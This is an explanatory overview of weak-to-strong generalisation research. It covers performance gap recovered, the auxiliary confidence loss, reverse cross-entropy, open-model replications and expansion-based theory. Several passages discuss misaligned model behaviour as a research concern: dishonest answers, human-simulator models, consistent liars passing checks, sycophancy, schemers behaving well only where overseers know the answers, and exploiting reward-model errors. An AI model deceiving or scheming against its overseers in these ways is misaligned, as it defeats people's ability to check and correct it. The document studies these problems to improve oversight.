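# Weak-to-strong generalisation with conservative and consistency-based objectives

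## Training a model that knows more than its supervisor

Weak-to-strong generalisation occurs when a capable model, trained on the flawed answers of a less capable supervisor, becomes more accurate than that supervisor. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues at OpenAI named it in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023). They wanted a way to study how people can train AI systems whose work they cannot fully check, a problem they expected to get worse. They give the example of an assistant that writes a million lines of complicated code. No human reviewer can reliably tell whether all of it does what the user wanted, whether it is safe to run, or whether the assistant's answers about it are honest.

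In reinforcement learning from human feedback, a standard way of turning a raw language model into a usable assistant, people rate the model's answers and training makes highly rated behaviour more likely. When the raters cannot tell good answers from bad ones, training rewards some of the bad ones. Ansh's *Scalable oversight and weak to strong generalization* traces this difficulty to ordinary machine learning's reliance on labellers who are better at the task than the model that learns from them. One response, called scalable oversight, is to strengthen the labellers, for example by letting them ask a model to criticise the answers they have to judge. Another is to keep the poor labels and get the model to generalise correctly from them, perhaps by changing the training objective, the quantity that training increases or decreases. Conservative and consistency-based objectives are examples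 of such changes.

People use "weak-to-strong generalisation" for the phenomenon, for the experiments that look for it, and for methods meant to produce it. A forum post, *Is weak to strong generalization an alignment technique*, argues that calling it a technique is a category mistake, since the original work offered a model of the problem. The objection has some merit, because a student can beat its supervisor in an experiment without anyone having a method that makes this happen reliably.

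### Small models in the supervisor's place

Experimenters cannot measure progress on questions that nobody can answer, so they use a small model in place of the human supervisor and a larger model in place of the system that knows more.

Both models start out pretrained. In pretraining, a language model learns to predict the next piece of text across an enormous body of writing. This gives it a great deal of knowledge but doesn't train it for any particular task. Developers then fine-tune it for a task. They take a much smaller set of labelled examples, such as solutions marked correct or incorrect, and adjust the model until its outputs match the labels.

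The experiment of Burns and colleagues then runs in three steps. They fine-tune a small model on true labels and collect its predictions on fresh examples; this model is the supervisor, and its predictions, some of them wrong, are the weak labels. They fine-tune a larger pretrained model, the student, on the weak labels alone. Finally they fine-tune another copy of the larger model on true labels, to find out how well it can do the task when the supervision is good. All three take the same test, and the result is a single number, the performance gap recovered (PGR):

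PGR = (student's score − supervisor's score) ÷ (score with true labels − supervisor's score)

If the supervisor gets 60% of the test right, the student trained on its labels gets 70%, and a copy of the student trained on true labels gets 80%, the student has closed 10 points of the 20-point gap, so its performance gap recovered (PGR) is 0.5. PGR is 0 when the student only matches its supervisor, 1 when it matches the copy trained on true labels, and negative when it does worse than its supervisor.

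PGR is a fraction, so it doesn't show the size of the gap. If the supervisor scores 78% and the ceiling is 80%, a student that scores 79% has a PGR of 0.5 after improving by only one point. PGR also requires true labels, which are unavailable for the tasks that motivate this research. The OpenAI team checked against true answers many times while developing their methods, but they held out their largest model and about half of their language tasks until late in the process.

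*Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (Wen, Ankner and colleagues, 2025) reports a real counterpart to the end points in the worked example, with people as the supervisors. Five annotators guessed which of two blog posts a man had written and were right about 60% of the time, while a language model with access to true labels reached 80%.

### Why the student might do better at all

Training rewards the student for matching the weak labels, so if 40 in every 100 are wrong, it penalises the student for getting those 40 right. A student that matched its supervisor perfectly would reproduce every mistake and score 60%. Burns and colleagues point out that plain fine-tuning should produce such a student given unlimited training data, but in their experiments students beat their supervisors in nearly every setting.

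To outperform its supervisor, the student has to disagree with it mostly where the supervisor is wrong. Suppose the supervisor answers 60 of 100 yes-or-no questions correctly. A student that corrects 15 of the 40 mistakes but gets 5 of the other 60 questions wrong scores 70. The weak labels don't show which answers are mistakes, so that information has to come from somewhere else, and the obvious candidate is pretraining.

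Elicitation means getting a model to use or report what it already knows, rather than teaching it something new. For example, a fluent French speaker who is given a vocabulary list with a third of the entries wrong will recognise that the task is translation and translate more accurately than the list. A beginner can only learn what is on the list, including the errors.

So the knowledge must already be in the pretrained student. Burns and colleagues found some evidence that it often was. On many of the tasks they tried, prompting their largest models with five correctly labelled examples was competitive with full fine-tuning, and five examples are hardly enough to teach a model a new task.

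A student that knows more than its supervisor must still identify the concept the supervisor intends. Researchers use "salience" to mean how readily a concept guides the model's answers without instruction. To test a concept that lacked salience, Wen and colleagues pretended to like only poems that mention the sun, and asked a model to sort pairs of poems into better and worse without any labels to learn from. The model could spot the word "sun", but its idea of a good poem had nothing to do with the sun, and it did no better than chance. Weak labels could have helped by indicating the concept, but only if the concept fit them better, or was more salient, than rival explanations of the same labels. One rival is always "whatever this supervisor would say".

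Teaching a model a new ability is easy to mistake for eliciting one it already had. Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026), in *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors*, observe that a hidden ability and a missing one can look identical before fine-tuning, and that accuracy can rise in both cases. A rise from 60% to 70% therefore does not by itself show whether training taught the ability or elicited it. They propose counting the bits needed to encode the training labels one after another, using the model's predictions as it learns, and subtracting the bits the finished model would need for the same number of fresh labels. The difference estimates how much usable information training added to the model.

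### Truthful and honest

Suppose a developer asks a model whether a program contains a bug, and the program does contain one. If the model has missed the bug and answers "no", its answer is wrong but honest. If it has found the bug and answers "no" because the developer will never notice, the same answer is dishonest. A model can also give a correct answer dishonestly, if it believes the program has no bug but answers "yes" because it expects the developer to think there is one.

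*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) precisely defines the difference between truthful and honest answers. An answer is truthful if it matches the world, and honest if it is the one the model considers most probable given what it has observed. Accuracy scores compare answers with the world, so in the example the honest model is marked wrong and the last of the lying models is marked right. PGR is calculated from accuracy scores, so it doesn't measure honesty either.

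A model can have accurate beliefs and still state falsehoods. In *The MASK Benchmark*, Ren, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) repeatedly asked models neutral factual questions and treated consistent answers as the models' beliefs. They then raised the same matters in situations that gave the models a reason to say something false. Across 27 models, those trained with more computing power had more accurate beliefs (a rank correlation of 0.87) but were, if anything, less honest (−0.60). The method assumes that a model believes the answers it gives consistently to neutral questions. Without some such assumption, honesty is hard to test. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) calls it "operationally undefined" where researchers have no insight into what a model takes to be true.

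Training a model to give true answers may not make it honest, even though Friedl and colleagues prove that the honest answers are the true ones for a sufficiently capable and well-informed model. The model can score just as well as a human simulator, by answering what its evaluator would believe. Scores can't distinguish a human simulator from an honest model on questions the evaluator can judge correctly. Weak-to-strong research is ultimately concerned with the questions the evaluator can't judge correctly. *Combining weak-to-strong generalization with scalable oversight*, an essay by Jan Leike of the OpenAI team, states the goal as models that always tell the truth, "even when we can't check".

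### Two families of objective

If the student already has the knowledge, the behaviour that trainers want should have recognisable properties, and Burns and colleagues suggest looking for ones that can be measured without true labels. The behaviour should be natural to the model, so that training does not have to change the model much, and it should be consistent. Each suggestion has led to a family of methods.

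A conservative objective limits the influence of the weak labels. The simplest kind adds a second term to the loss, the quantity that training tries to make small:

loss = disagreement with the weak labels + λ × distance from the student's prior

The prior is what the pretrained student would answer before seeing any weak labels, and the experimenter chooses λ. At λ = 0, training is plain fine-tuning on the weak labels, including the supervisor's errors. At a very large λ, the labels have no effect and the student stays as pretraining left it. An intermediate λ is meant to give the labels enough weight to show the student which task is intended, but not enough to overwrite what it already knows about that task. Other conservative methods keep the loss unchanged and discount or discard doubtful labels. Still others aim for uncertain answers rather than confident errors.

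"Conservative" is used here for convenience to cover all of these methods, which are described elsewhere as regularised, selective or cautious. The literature has no agreed definition. Burns and colleagues write of regularisation towards what the model already knows. Zeinalpour and Najafi (2026), in *An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, survey theories in which the student gains from heavier regularisation than its supervisor had, or from stopping training early. *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) estimates which questions the student can already answer and uses smoothed supervisor labels for the rest, while *Trust Functions* (2026) works on the labels before training begins, by estimating when the supervisor can be trusted. Some of the methods have opposite effects, since OpenAI's technique makes the student more confident in its answers and a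 rule that favours uncertainty makes it less confident. Most of them rely on the assumption that when the student and the labels conflict, the student is more often right. If pretraining left the student with a wrong answer, a conservative objective helps preserve it.

A consistency-based objective rewards answers that agree with one another across rephrasings of a question, related questions, or several models. For example, two different answers to the same sum cannot both be correct, and if response A is better than response B, then B is not better than A. Wen and colleagues search for a set of labels that breaks few such rules and in which the pretrained model can predict each label from all the others. Their method uses no labels from a supervisor, whereas a purely conservative objective needs them.

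Agreement among a model's labels is easy to check but only indirectly related to truth. Labelling every statement true makes each label perfectly predictable from the others, so Wen and colleagues need their logical rules to exclude that solution. *Combining weak-to-strong generalization with scalable oversight* acknowledges a more worrying possibility, that a model which passes every consistency check either tells the truth or is "an incredibly consistent liar". Leike replies that each added check raises the ability a liar would need, but this is reassuring only while the checks demand more ability than the models have.

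### Where the stand-in differs from people

Language models learn from human writing, so a capable student model has probably learned in detail how people reason and where they go wrong, but has not learned a smaller model's errors in comparable detail. OpenAI's *Weak-to-strong generalization* (2023), the announcement that came with the paper, warns that future models may find weak human errors easier to imitate than current students find the errors of weak models. If so, students in the experiments copy fewer of their supervisors' errors than future models would copy from human supervisors.

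Later work gives this worry some support. *Language Models Embody and Amplify Human Cognitive Distortions* (2026) reviews classic psychological tasks on which language models reproduce human biases, often in exaggerated form. This suggests that a student could match its supervisor's biases, though the tasks don't test what a student learns from biased labels. *Iterative Label Refinement Matters More than Preference Optimization under Weak Supervision* (2025) adds that errors under weak supervision tend to be systematic because they come from faulty reasoning or social bias. Unlike scattered mistakes, systematic errors follow a pattern that a student can learn. *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (Harris, Corra and colleagues, 2026) gives sycophancy as the typical case. If raters like answers that agree with them, the short rule "agree with the rater" explains much of their feedback.

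Pretraining may also make elicitation look easier than it will be for skills beyond the human level. Students in these experiments have read a great deal of competent human judgement, quite possibly including discussion of the kind of question they are tested on. No such record would exist for a superhuman skill, and Burns and colleagues think it might be more latent and harder to elicit. In an encouraging result from computer vision, they used AlexNet, an old image classifier, to supervise a model pretrained without class labels, and the student still did significantly better than AlexNet.

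The students in these experiments are presumably not working against their supervisors. Ansh would assess methods separately for models that scheme against their overseers and models that do not, and does not yet see a clear way to become confident that weak-to-strong training works on schemers. A schemer could behave well only where people already know the answers.

Methods that work on small models may also fail on large ones. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues report methods that recovered most of the gap between two small models. But when they tried one of the best on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's production training system, the gain was within the noise. They suspect they elicited the larger model's preferences badly, and they tried only one simple way of eliciting them.

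Some of these differences can be tested. Burns and colleagues propose having children of about nine label the data for the strongest models available, to see whether the results resemble those from using small models as supervisors.

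## The first experiments and the confidence loss

The field began in December 2023, when Burns and colleagues ran the experiment described above on models from the GPT-4 family. The models shared GPT-4's general design and pretraining data and had no training as assistants. Pretraining the largest took about ten million times as much computing power as pretraining the smallest. In the runs with the largest gap in capability, a supervisor about as capable as GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 model, labelled the data for GPT-4.

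They used three kinds of task. The first was language classification, with 22 standard datasets on subjects such as ethics, common sense and the sentiment of tweets. They turned every dataset into yes-or-no questions, so a multiple-choice science question became a series of question-and-answer pairs, each either correct or incorrect. The weak labels here were probabilities. If a supervisor gave an answer a 70% chance of being correct, the student trained on 0.7.

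The second task was chess. The model read the moves of a game up to some position and had to produce the best next move. The weak label was the single move to which the supervisor gave the highest probability. The third task was reward modelling, which means predicting which of two replies from an assistant a person would prefer. The data for this task were comparisons OpenAI had collected to train ChatGPT.

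How much students gained from plain fine-tuning varied a great deal between the tasks:

| Task | PGR with plain fine-tuning | With a larger student |
|---|---|---|
| Language classification | above 0.2 even with very weak supervisors, often above 0.5 for the largest students | rises |
| Chess puzzles | near 0 with the smallest supervisors, above 0.4 for some small gaps | falls |
| Reward modelling | about 0.1, almost never above 0.2 | roughly constant |

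In chess, some students trained on labels from very weak supervisors did worse than the same model with no fine-tuning. Their pretraining data included games by fairly strong players, so the weak labels seem to have damaged a skill the students already had.

Chess students did well when the supervisor was close to them in size, so the team tried crossing a large gap in several small steps. The smallest model labelled puzzles for a somewhat larger one, which labelled new puzzles for the next, with two intermediate models before the final student. This raised PGR in chess, especially for the largest students. It brought only small gains on the language tasks and none in reward modelling, where a wider gap had not been the problem.

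### The reward-modelling result

A low PGR is more worrying in reward modelling than in chess, because developers train assistants on the scores that reward models give. A reward model learns from a limited number of human comparisons between replies. When the replies are too difficult for people to judge, developers have to hope that the reward model has learned what the judges were trying to assess, and not just the judgments they tended to give.

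A PGR of 0.1 means that this mostly didn't happen. The reward model was only slightly better than its weak supervisor, and an assistant trained on its scores would learn to score well with a reward model of about that quality. Burns and colleagues concluded that reinforcement learning from human feedback, without further work, will probably scale poorly to superhuman models. They measured only the reward model's accuracy and never trained an assistant against it, so their figures don't account for the risk that an assistant finds and exploits the reward model's mistakes during training.

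They did find a partial remedy. Before any training on preferences, they trained the student to predict the text of the dataset's conversations and replies, both good and bad. This was meant to make the subject more salient to the student without showing it which replies people preferred, and it raised PGR by 0.1 to 0.2. When they also stopped training at the best possible moment, PGR reached 0.3 to 0.4, but finding that moment requires true labels. Some of the replies came from people or stronger models, so the student may also have gained some ability from training on them.

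### A loss that lets the student disagree

The usual loss for classification is cross-entropy. If the weak label gives "yes" a probability q and the student gives it a probability p, then

cross-entropy = −q log p − (1 − q) log(1 − p)

This is smallest when p equals q. Plain fine-tuning therefore rewards the student for reproducing the supervisor's answers and also its doubts.

The auxiliary confidence loss of Burns and colleagues adds a second target, which comes from the student:

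loss = (1 − a) × CE(student, weak label) + a × CE(student, student's own thresholded answer)

CE stands for cross-entropy. The first term is ordinary training on the weak label. For the second, the procedure takes the student's current prediction, rounds it to a flat yes or no by comparing it with a threshold, and treats the result as if it were a label. The weight a, between 0 and 1, sets how much the student's own answer counts. The two terms are equivalent to a single cross-entropy with a blended target:

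target = (1 − a) × weak label + a × thresholded answer

Suppose the question is whether a program contains a bug. The student gives "yes" a probability of 0.8 and the supervisor gives it 0.3. With a threshold of 0.5, the student's answer becomes 1, or "yes". The gradient pushes the student's log-odds for "yes" in proportion to the target minus the student's current probability, so a negative difference pushes the student towards "no".

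| a | Blended target | Push on "yes" |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.30 | −0.50 |
| 0.2 | 0.44 | −0.36 |
| 0.5 | 0.65 | −0.15 |
| 0.75 | 0.825 | +0.025 |

At a = 0.2 the student moves towards "no", and once its probability drops below 0.5 its thresholded answer flips to 0. The target then falls to 0.24 and the student's own answer adds to the push. At a = 0.5 the student becomes less sure, but its target is still on the "yes" side, so it can go on disagreeing. Above about 0.71, training makes the student more confident in its original answer, against the label. (This treats the example on its own. In practice every other example in the batch changes the same weights.)

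Burns and colleagues increased a linearly from 0 over the first fifth of training, to a maximum of 0.75 for their largest students and 0.5 for the rest. Early in training, a student may not yet have learned what the task is, so this warm-up lets the weak labels indicate the task before the student's own predictions begin to affect the loss.

The procedure also reset the threshold for each batch so that exactly half the examples counted as "yes". With a fixed threshold of 0.5, a student could reduce the second term by confidently answering "yes" to everything, because that term shrinks as the student grows more confident. If most of the batch scored above 0.8, the student in the example would count as answering "no". Half is the right proportion only because the team had balanced their datasets. For other data, they would estimate the proportion from the weak labels. In most settings the balancing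 made little difference, though in a few it helped significantly.

The balancing is also practical only when there are few possible answers, and free text and chess moves have far too many. The team tried a variant that needs no balancing, in which the target is proportional to the product of the supervisor's and the student's probabilities. It beat plain fine-tuning on two language tasks but did worse than the main version.

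### How much it helped

With the smallest supervisor and the largest student, the confidence loss raised the median PGR on the language tasks from about 0.25 to nearly 0.8. On many datasets the student recovered almost the whole gap. In the paper's comparison, GPT-4 with a GPT-2-level supervisor performed close to GPT-3.5. By 2026, methods found by automated AI researchers had reached a PGR of 0.97, although the supervisor and student were much smaller models.

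The gain depended heavily on the size of the gap between supervisor and student. Smaller students did slightly worse with the confidence loss than without it. The loss also failed to help, or did harm, on some datasets where larger models score lower than smaller ones even with true labels. The improvement from 0.25 to 0.8 is therefore a result for one extreme pairing of supervisor and student on one family of tasks.

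The team also tried simpler ways of encouraging confidence, penalising either predictions close to 0.5 or the entropy of the predictions, which measures how evenly the student spreads its probability. Both seemed to help in quick trials that trained only a small classifier on top of a frozen student, but they generally did less well than the main loss under full fine-tuning. Standard regularisation did not seem to be enough either. Stronger weight decay and dropout brought no significant improvement, though the team did not tune them carefully.

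### Whether students copy mistakes

The case for the confidence loss is that plain fine-tuning teaches students their supervisors' mistakes. Burns and colleagues checked this in several ways.

They first tracked accuracy during training. When the gap between student and supervisor was large, the student's accuracy on the true answers often rose and then fell before it had finished one pass through the data. Ordinary overfitting, in which a model memorises particular examples, can't explain this, because the student had not yet seen any example twice. It was apparently learning the supervisor's habits. Using true labels to stop training at the best point would have raised PGR by about 0.05 in reward modelling and 0.15 on the language tasks. For large gaps on the language tasks, choosing the stopping point with true labels instead of weak ones raised PGR by about 0.15 under plain fine-tuning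 but only about 0.05 with the confidence loss, so the new loss had removed much of the problem.

They also counted how often the student and supervisor gave the same answer. The student in the earlier example scored 70 out of 100 by correcting 15 of its supervisor's 40 mistakes and adding 5 of its own. It agreed with the supervisor on 80 questions, and both were wrong on 25 of those. Whenever agreement exceeds the supervisor's accuracy, the student must share some of the supervisor's errors. Under plain fine-tuning, agreement was consistently high in all three kinds of task, and often well above the supervisor's accuracy.

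The confidence loss lowered the student's agreement with its supervisor, mostly on questions the supervisor had got wrong. In a handful of the most successful cases, the student matched the true answers, which it never saw, more often than the supervisor's labels, which it was trained on. For example, a student that corrected 30 of the supervisor's 40 mistakes and added 5 of its own would have 85 answers correct but only 65 in common with its supervisor.

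Larger students agreed with their supervisor less often than smaller ones did, especially on questions where the supervisor was wrong. This is surprising because a larger model has more capacity to fit any pattern in the supervisor's mistakes, and training rewarded it for doing so. The trend also appeared when the team measured probabilities instead of final answers. Theorists call the disagreement that remains between student and supervisor after training "misfit", and relate it to how much the student gains.

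The trend may reflect the errors of small language models more than the behaviour of students in general. To test this, the team built artificial supervisors whose errors were either very easy or impossible to predict. In one experiment, the supervisor and student were both simple classifiers using features from a language model's internal activations, and the supervisor could use only some of the student's features. The student could therefore reproduce the supervisor exactly, and it ended up barely more accurate than the supervisor. When the team instead flipped true labels at random, matching the first supervisor's error rate, the student became far more accurate than its labels. Random errors have no pattern to learn, so with enough data they cancel out.

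They then made several sets of weak labels for the same language datasets, all with the same accuracy but with the errors in different places. PGR varied widely between the sets. When the errors fell on the longest questions, students learned to reproduce them much faster than they learned a real weak model's errors. A supervisor's accuracy is therefore a poor guide to what a student will learn from it. Human errors tend to be systematic, so they may well resemble the errors on long questions more than random ones.

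The copying does not seem to extend to all of the student's internal representations. The team trained linear probes, simple classifiers that read a model's internal activations, on true labels. A probe reached 72% accuracy on the original student and 78% after the student had been fine-tuned on weak labels, compared with 82% for full fine-tuning on true labels. Training on flawed answers had made the correct ones easier to read from the student's activations, even though the student's own answers were less accurate than the probe's.

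### Reversing the loss

*Revisiting Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Theory and Practice* (2025) also lets the student be more confident than its supervisor, but does so by turning the comparison between them around. The standard loss averages over the supervisor's probabilities, and the reversed one averages over the student's:

reverse cross-entropy = −p log q − (1 − p) log(1 − q)

Suppose the supervisor gives "yes" a probability of 0.6. Ordinary cross-entropy is lowest when the student also answers 0.6, and it is infinite if the student is certain of "yes", because the supervisor gave "no" some probability. Under reverse cross-entropy, the loss is 0.67 if the student answers 0.6 but only 0.51 if it is certain of "yes". The student therefore does best by putting all its probability on whichever answer the supervisor gives the higher probability.

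Reverse Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence is closely related to reverse cross-entropy. KL divergence measures how far one set of probabilities is from another, and its two directions penalise different mistakes. The forward direction heavily penalises a student for giving very little probability to an answer to which the supervisor gave substantial probability, so a student that cannot match the supervisor exactly tends to spread its probability. The reverse direction penalises a student for putting probability where the supervisor put almost none, but penalises it less for choosing one plausible answer and dropping the rest. If the student can match the supervisor exactly, doing so minimises both directions. Reverse cross-entropy equals reverse KL plus the entropy of the student's answer, and this extra term makes certainty optimal.

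Reversing the cross-entropy also reduces the supervisor's influence on a student that is already confident, which makes it a conservative objective in the sense used here. If the student assigns "yes" a probability of 0.05 and the supervisor assigns it 0.6, the gradient on the student's log-odds has a magnitude of 0.55 under ordinary cross-entropy and about 0.02 under reverse cross-entropy.

Xu, Yao and colleagues (2025) tested this idea most directly in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Bregman Bias-Variance Decomposition*, by shrinking labels towards 0.5 without changing which answer each one favoured. At the extreme, a label of 1 became 0.5005. Students trained with reverse cross-entropy kept their high accuracy, while the accuracy of those trained with ordinary cross-entropy dropped rapidly. The formulas predict this, since a student that answers 0.5 to everything comes close to minimising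 the ordinary loss on such labels. Their theory also supports the idea, because its upper bound on the student's error rises with the student's entropy, which gives confident students a better guarantee. But the bound also has a remainder, and their proof that it vanishes covers only a different loss in a simplified model.

Results with labels from real supervisors are mixed. Xu and colleagues trained six pairings of GPT-2 and Qwen models on each of two preference datasets. On HH-RLHF, where students scored between 66% and 71%, reverse cross-entropy beat the ordinary loss in all six pairings, by 0.2 to 1.4 points. On CAI-Harmless, where students scored above 92%, it did worse in five of the six, by up to 1.1 points. The confidence loss also beat the ordinary loss in all six pairings on HH-RLHF and did worse in five of the six on CAI-Harmless. A plausible explanation is that an accurate supervisor's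 uncertainty is informative, so a loss that rounds it away discards useful information.

Earlier evidence on CAI-Harmless was more favourable to the reverse direction. *Revisiting Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Theory and Practice* compared the two directions with GPT-2 models on that dataset, adding a confidence term to both, and found that the reverse version consistently did better. It gave this term a low weight, a = 0.2, because small batches made the term unstable. Without the term, Xu and colleagues found reverse cross-entropy ahead in one GPT-2 pairing and less than a tenth of a point behind in the other two. Any advantage for the reverse version on this dataset is evidently small and depends on the set-up.

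Xu and colleagues got their most dependable results by using each loss where it works best, with reverse cross-entropy on the labels the supervisor was least sure of and ordinary cross-entropy on the rest. This combination beat ordinary cross-entropy alone in all twelve comparisons, by 0.03 to 3.2 points.

### Replications with open models

OpenAI's models were private, so outsiders could not repeat the original runs. EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, repeated the design with openly available models, using a Qwen1.5 model of 0.5 billion parameters to supervise a Llama 3 model of 8 billion. It used 25 language datasets and set aside four on which every model was already almost perfect. The student beat its supervisor on all 21 others. The basic effect therefore does not depend on OpenAI's models, or on the student and supervisor coming from the same family.

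The improvements replicated less well. The confidence loss beat plain cross-entropy on 16 of the 21 datasets, but two statistical tests that account for the size of each difference gave p-values of 0.135 and 0.079. The five losses must have been fairly large compared with the wins. EleutherAI points out that the original experiments also found little effect around these student and supervisor sizes. The replication therefore neither confirms nor contradicts the jump from 0.25 to 0.8, which came from a much wider gap between student and supervisor.

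EleutherAI tried other ways of giving the student's existing knowledge more weight:

- An entropy penalty, which is what the confidence loss becomes if the student's prediction is left unrounded, was not convincingly better than cross-entropy.
- Training only on the examples about which the student was still unsure was no better.
- Having the trained student relabel its own training data, and then training a fresh copy on the new labels, brought no consistent improvement over two rounds.
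- Probes on the student's activations did poorly, whether they answered the questions directly, replaced the weak labels or picked out suspicious labels to drop. On some datasets they did beat the student.

EleutherAI suggests that plain fine-tuning may already have elicited nearly everything the student knew about these tasks, which would leave little for a better loss to recover. The results are consistent with this explanation, but also with these particular methods being poor at eliciting the knowledge that remained.

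*When In-Distribution Gains Fail* (Le, Cao and colleagues, 2026) returned to reward modelling, the weakest part of the original results. It used Llama 3 and Qwen3 models of one to two billion parameters to supervise models of eight billion, on six datasets about helpful or harmless replies. Plain fine-tuning did much better than the 2023 PGR of 0.1 would suggest. On new examples from the dataset they had trained on, students came on average within about one point of the accuracy they would have reached with true labels. But the supervisors were often only a few points below that accuracy themselves, so this gap was far easier to close than the one between GPT-2 and GPT-4.

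The confidence loss made no reliable difference. Across twelve combinations of model family and dataset, it beat plain fine-tuning in six and lost in six. The student did worse than its supervisor in five cases, compared with three for plain fine-tuning. One of the successes has a PGR of more than 15, but the supervisor there was less than a tenth of a point below the ceiling, so a gain of about one point was more than fifteen times the gap. PGR is close to meaningless when the gap is this small, and raw accuracy is the better guide.

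Le and colleagues also tested the reward models on unseen datasets of the same general kind. Students trained with either loss fell more than six points short of a student trained on true labels. Most of that shortfall remained when the training labels were correct, so it came mainly from the change of dataset. Weak supervision accounted for roughly one point, which the confidence loss barely reduced.

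### When the student's own answer is wrong

The calculation in the worked example did not depend on whether the program had a bug. If it has none, the supervisor's lean towards "no" was correct, and with a = 0.75 training still pushes the student towards "yes". The confidence term strengthens the student's current prediction, and reverse cross-entropy similarly protects an answer to which the student already assigns high probability. Like most conservative objectives, both rely on the student being right in most of its disagreements with the supervisor. On the language tasks, GPT-4 was usually right when it disagreed with a GPT-2-level model. When the gap between the models is narrower, the student is right in closer to half of the disagreements, which may be why the benefit disappears.

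EleutherAI explains this in terms of evidence and priors. The weak labels are better evidence for "whatever the supervisor would say" than for the truth, since the supervisor's own rule fits them perfectly. The student therefore learns the truth only if it started out much more inclined towards the truth than towards imitating the supervisor. A confidence term strengthens the student's initial inclination, whatever it is. EleutherAI expects that a student that relabelled its own data for many rounds would settle on whatever function was most salient to it, possibly one unrelated to the original task.

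Another difficulty is that the thresholded answer comes from the student partway through training, not from the pretrained model. If the student has already started to copy its supervisor, the second term reinforces the copying. Burns and colleagues tested an extreme case by adding a sentence to every question that presented the weak label as somebody's opinion and asked the student what it thought. The student could then match its training labels perfectly by repeating the opinion. Average PGR fell from around 0.2 to 0.002 under plain fine-tuning, and from around 0.8 to 0.046 with the confidence loss, with wide variation between tasks. The loss still helped on several tasks, but on most the student had probably adopted the stated opinion as its own answer by the time that answer began to count in the loss.

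A model that can predict human judgements well would be in a similar position even without the added sentence. The confidence loss could then turn it into a more confident human simulator, and developers would not be able to detect this from the loss. EleutherAI concludes that they would need a validation set with answers more reliable than ordinary human judgement to find out which way such a model had generalised.

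## Why a student may not copy its supervisor's errors

In OpenAI's experiments, large students avoided many of their supervisors' mistakes, although training rewarded copying them. Theorists have two main explanations. One is that the student treats similar questions alike, so it can't copy a mistake on one question without also getting similar questions wrong, including some that the supervisor labelled correctly. The other is that fine-tuning can reach only a limited set of answers, and the one closest to the supervisor's labels may be closer to the truth than the labels are. The assumptions behind each explanation determine which errors a student drops and which it keeps.

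### Mistakes on similar questions

*Theoretical Analysis of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Lang, Sontag and Vijayaraghavan, 2024) studies a very crude supervisor, a rule that labels a film review positive if "incredible" appears in it more often than "horrible", negative if "horrible" appears more often, and otherwise gives no label. A student that only counts words can reproduce this rule exactly by giving weight to those two words and ignoring all others. It then makes every mistake the rule makes and has no basis for judging the reviews the rule skipped. A student built on a pretrained model's representation of the whole review can't match the rule so closely, and this may make it more accurate.

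Such a student can improve on the rule in two ways. It may correctly judge reviews that the rule labelled wrongly, which Lang and colleagues call pseudolabel correction. It may also do well on reviews that the rule did not label, which they call coverage expansion. Earlier theory accounted for neither. Much of it treated wrong labels as random corruption, whereas a rule gives the same review the same wrong label every time. For a supervisor that is wrong 20% of the time, one earlier bound guaranteed only that the student's error rate on the labelled reviews would be no higher than 64%.

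A small example shows how pseudolabel correction works. Suppose a test has 100 yes-or-no questions, in ten groups of ten paraphrases, and the supervisor gets 80 of them right. The student has to answer all the paraphrases in a group alike. To match as many weak labels as possible, it gives each group the answer that the supervisor gave most often in that group. Its accuracy then depends entirely on where the supervisor's 20 mistakes fall:

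| Supervisor's 20 mistakes | Student's mistakes | Student's accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| two in every group | 0 | 100% |
| all ten questions in two groups | 20 | 80% |
| six in each of three groups, two in a fourth | 30 | 70% |

When the supervisor mislabels two of the ten questions in every group, the student could match those errors only by getting the other eight questions wrong, so it ignores them and becomes fully accurate. When the supervisor mislabels every question in two groups, the labels within each group agree, and the student copies every error. When the supervisor mislabels six questions in a group, the student also gets wrong the four that the supervisor answered correctly.

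Carelessness would tend to cause the scattered mistakes in the first row, and misconceptions the systematic ones in the second. Someone who misunderstands a point will probably get it wrong however the question is worded.

Lang and colleagues turn the idea into a condition on the data. Every question has a neighbourhood, such as its paraphrases, and N(U) is the set of all neighbours of the questions in a set U. For two sets of questions A and B, the data satisfy (c, q)-expansion if

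P(N(U) | A) > c × P(U | B) for every U within B that has P(U | B) > q

Here P(U | B) is the fraction of B that lies in U. For pseudolabel correction, B contains the correctly labelled questions and A the wrongly labelled ones. Any sizeable set of correctly labelled questions must then have neighbours among a proportionate share of the wrongly labelled ones, and c sets how large that share must be. The condition only has to hold for sets that a student of the kind being considered could produce through its pattern of right and wrong answers.

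In the first row of the example, any three groups contain 30% of the correctly labelled questions, and the paraphrases of those questions include 30% of the wrongly labelled ones, so any c below 1 works. In the second row, no wrongly labelled question has a correctly labelled paraphrase, so c can't be above 0.

Expansion leads to a bound on the student's error, which applies separately to the questions whose true answer is "yes" and those whose true answer is "no":

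student's error ≤ disagreement with weak labels + α(1 − 1.5c) + [2α ÷ (1 − 2α)] × inconsistent share

The bound requires the supervisor's error rate, α, to be below a half. It also requires that the student doesn't disagree with the labels, or contradict itself, too often. The inconsistent share is the fraction of questions that have at least one neighbouring question the student answers differently.

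Suppose the supervisor's mistakes fall equally on the two true answers. If it makes two mistakes in every group, c is almost 1 and the student disagrees with 20% of the labels, so the bound is 0.2 + 0.2 × (1 − 1.5) = 0.1. The student's real error is 0, so the bound is loose, but it is still half the supervisor's error. If the supervisor instead mislabels two whole groups, the disagreement and c are both 0, so the bound is 0.2, which is exactly the student's error.

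Language models don't answer every paraphrase of a question the same way, so Lang and colleagues also prove versions of their results for students that, on most questions, give the same answer as they give on most neighbouring questions. These versions need a stronger form of expansion, one that would still hold if a few unusual links between questions were removed.

They tested the theory on film reviews from IMDb. Machine-written paraphrases served as neighbours, and the student was a simple classifier on top of a pretrained text representation. The student's errors below are the worst of five training runs:

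| True sentiment | Measured c | Rule's error | Bound on student's error | Student's error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Negative | 0.848 | 11% | 5% | 4% |
| Positive | 0.497 | 33% | 37% | 35% |

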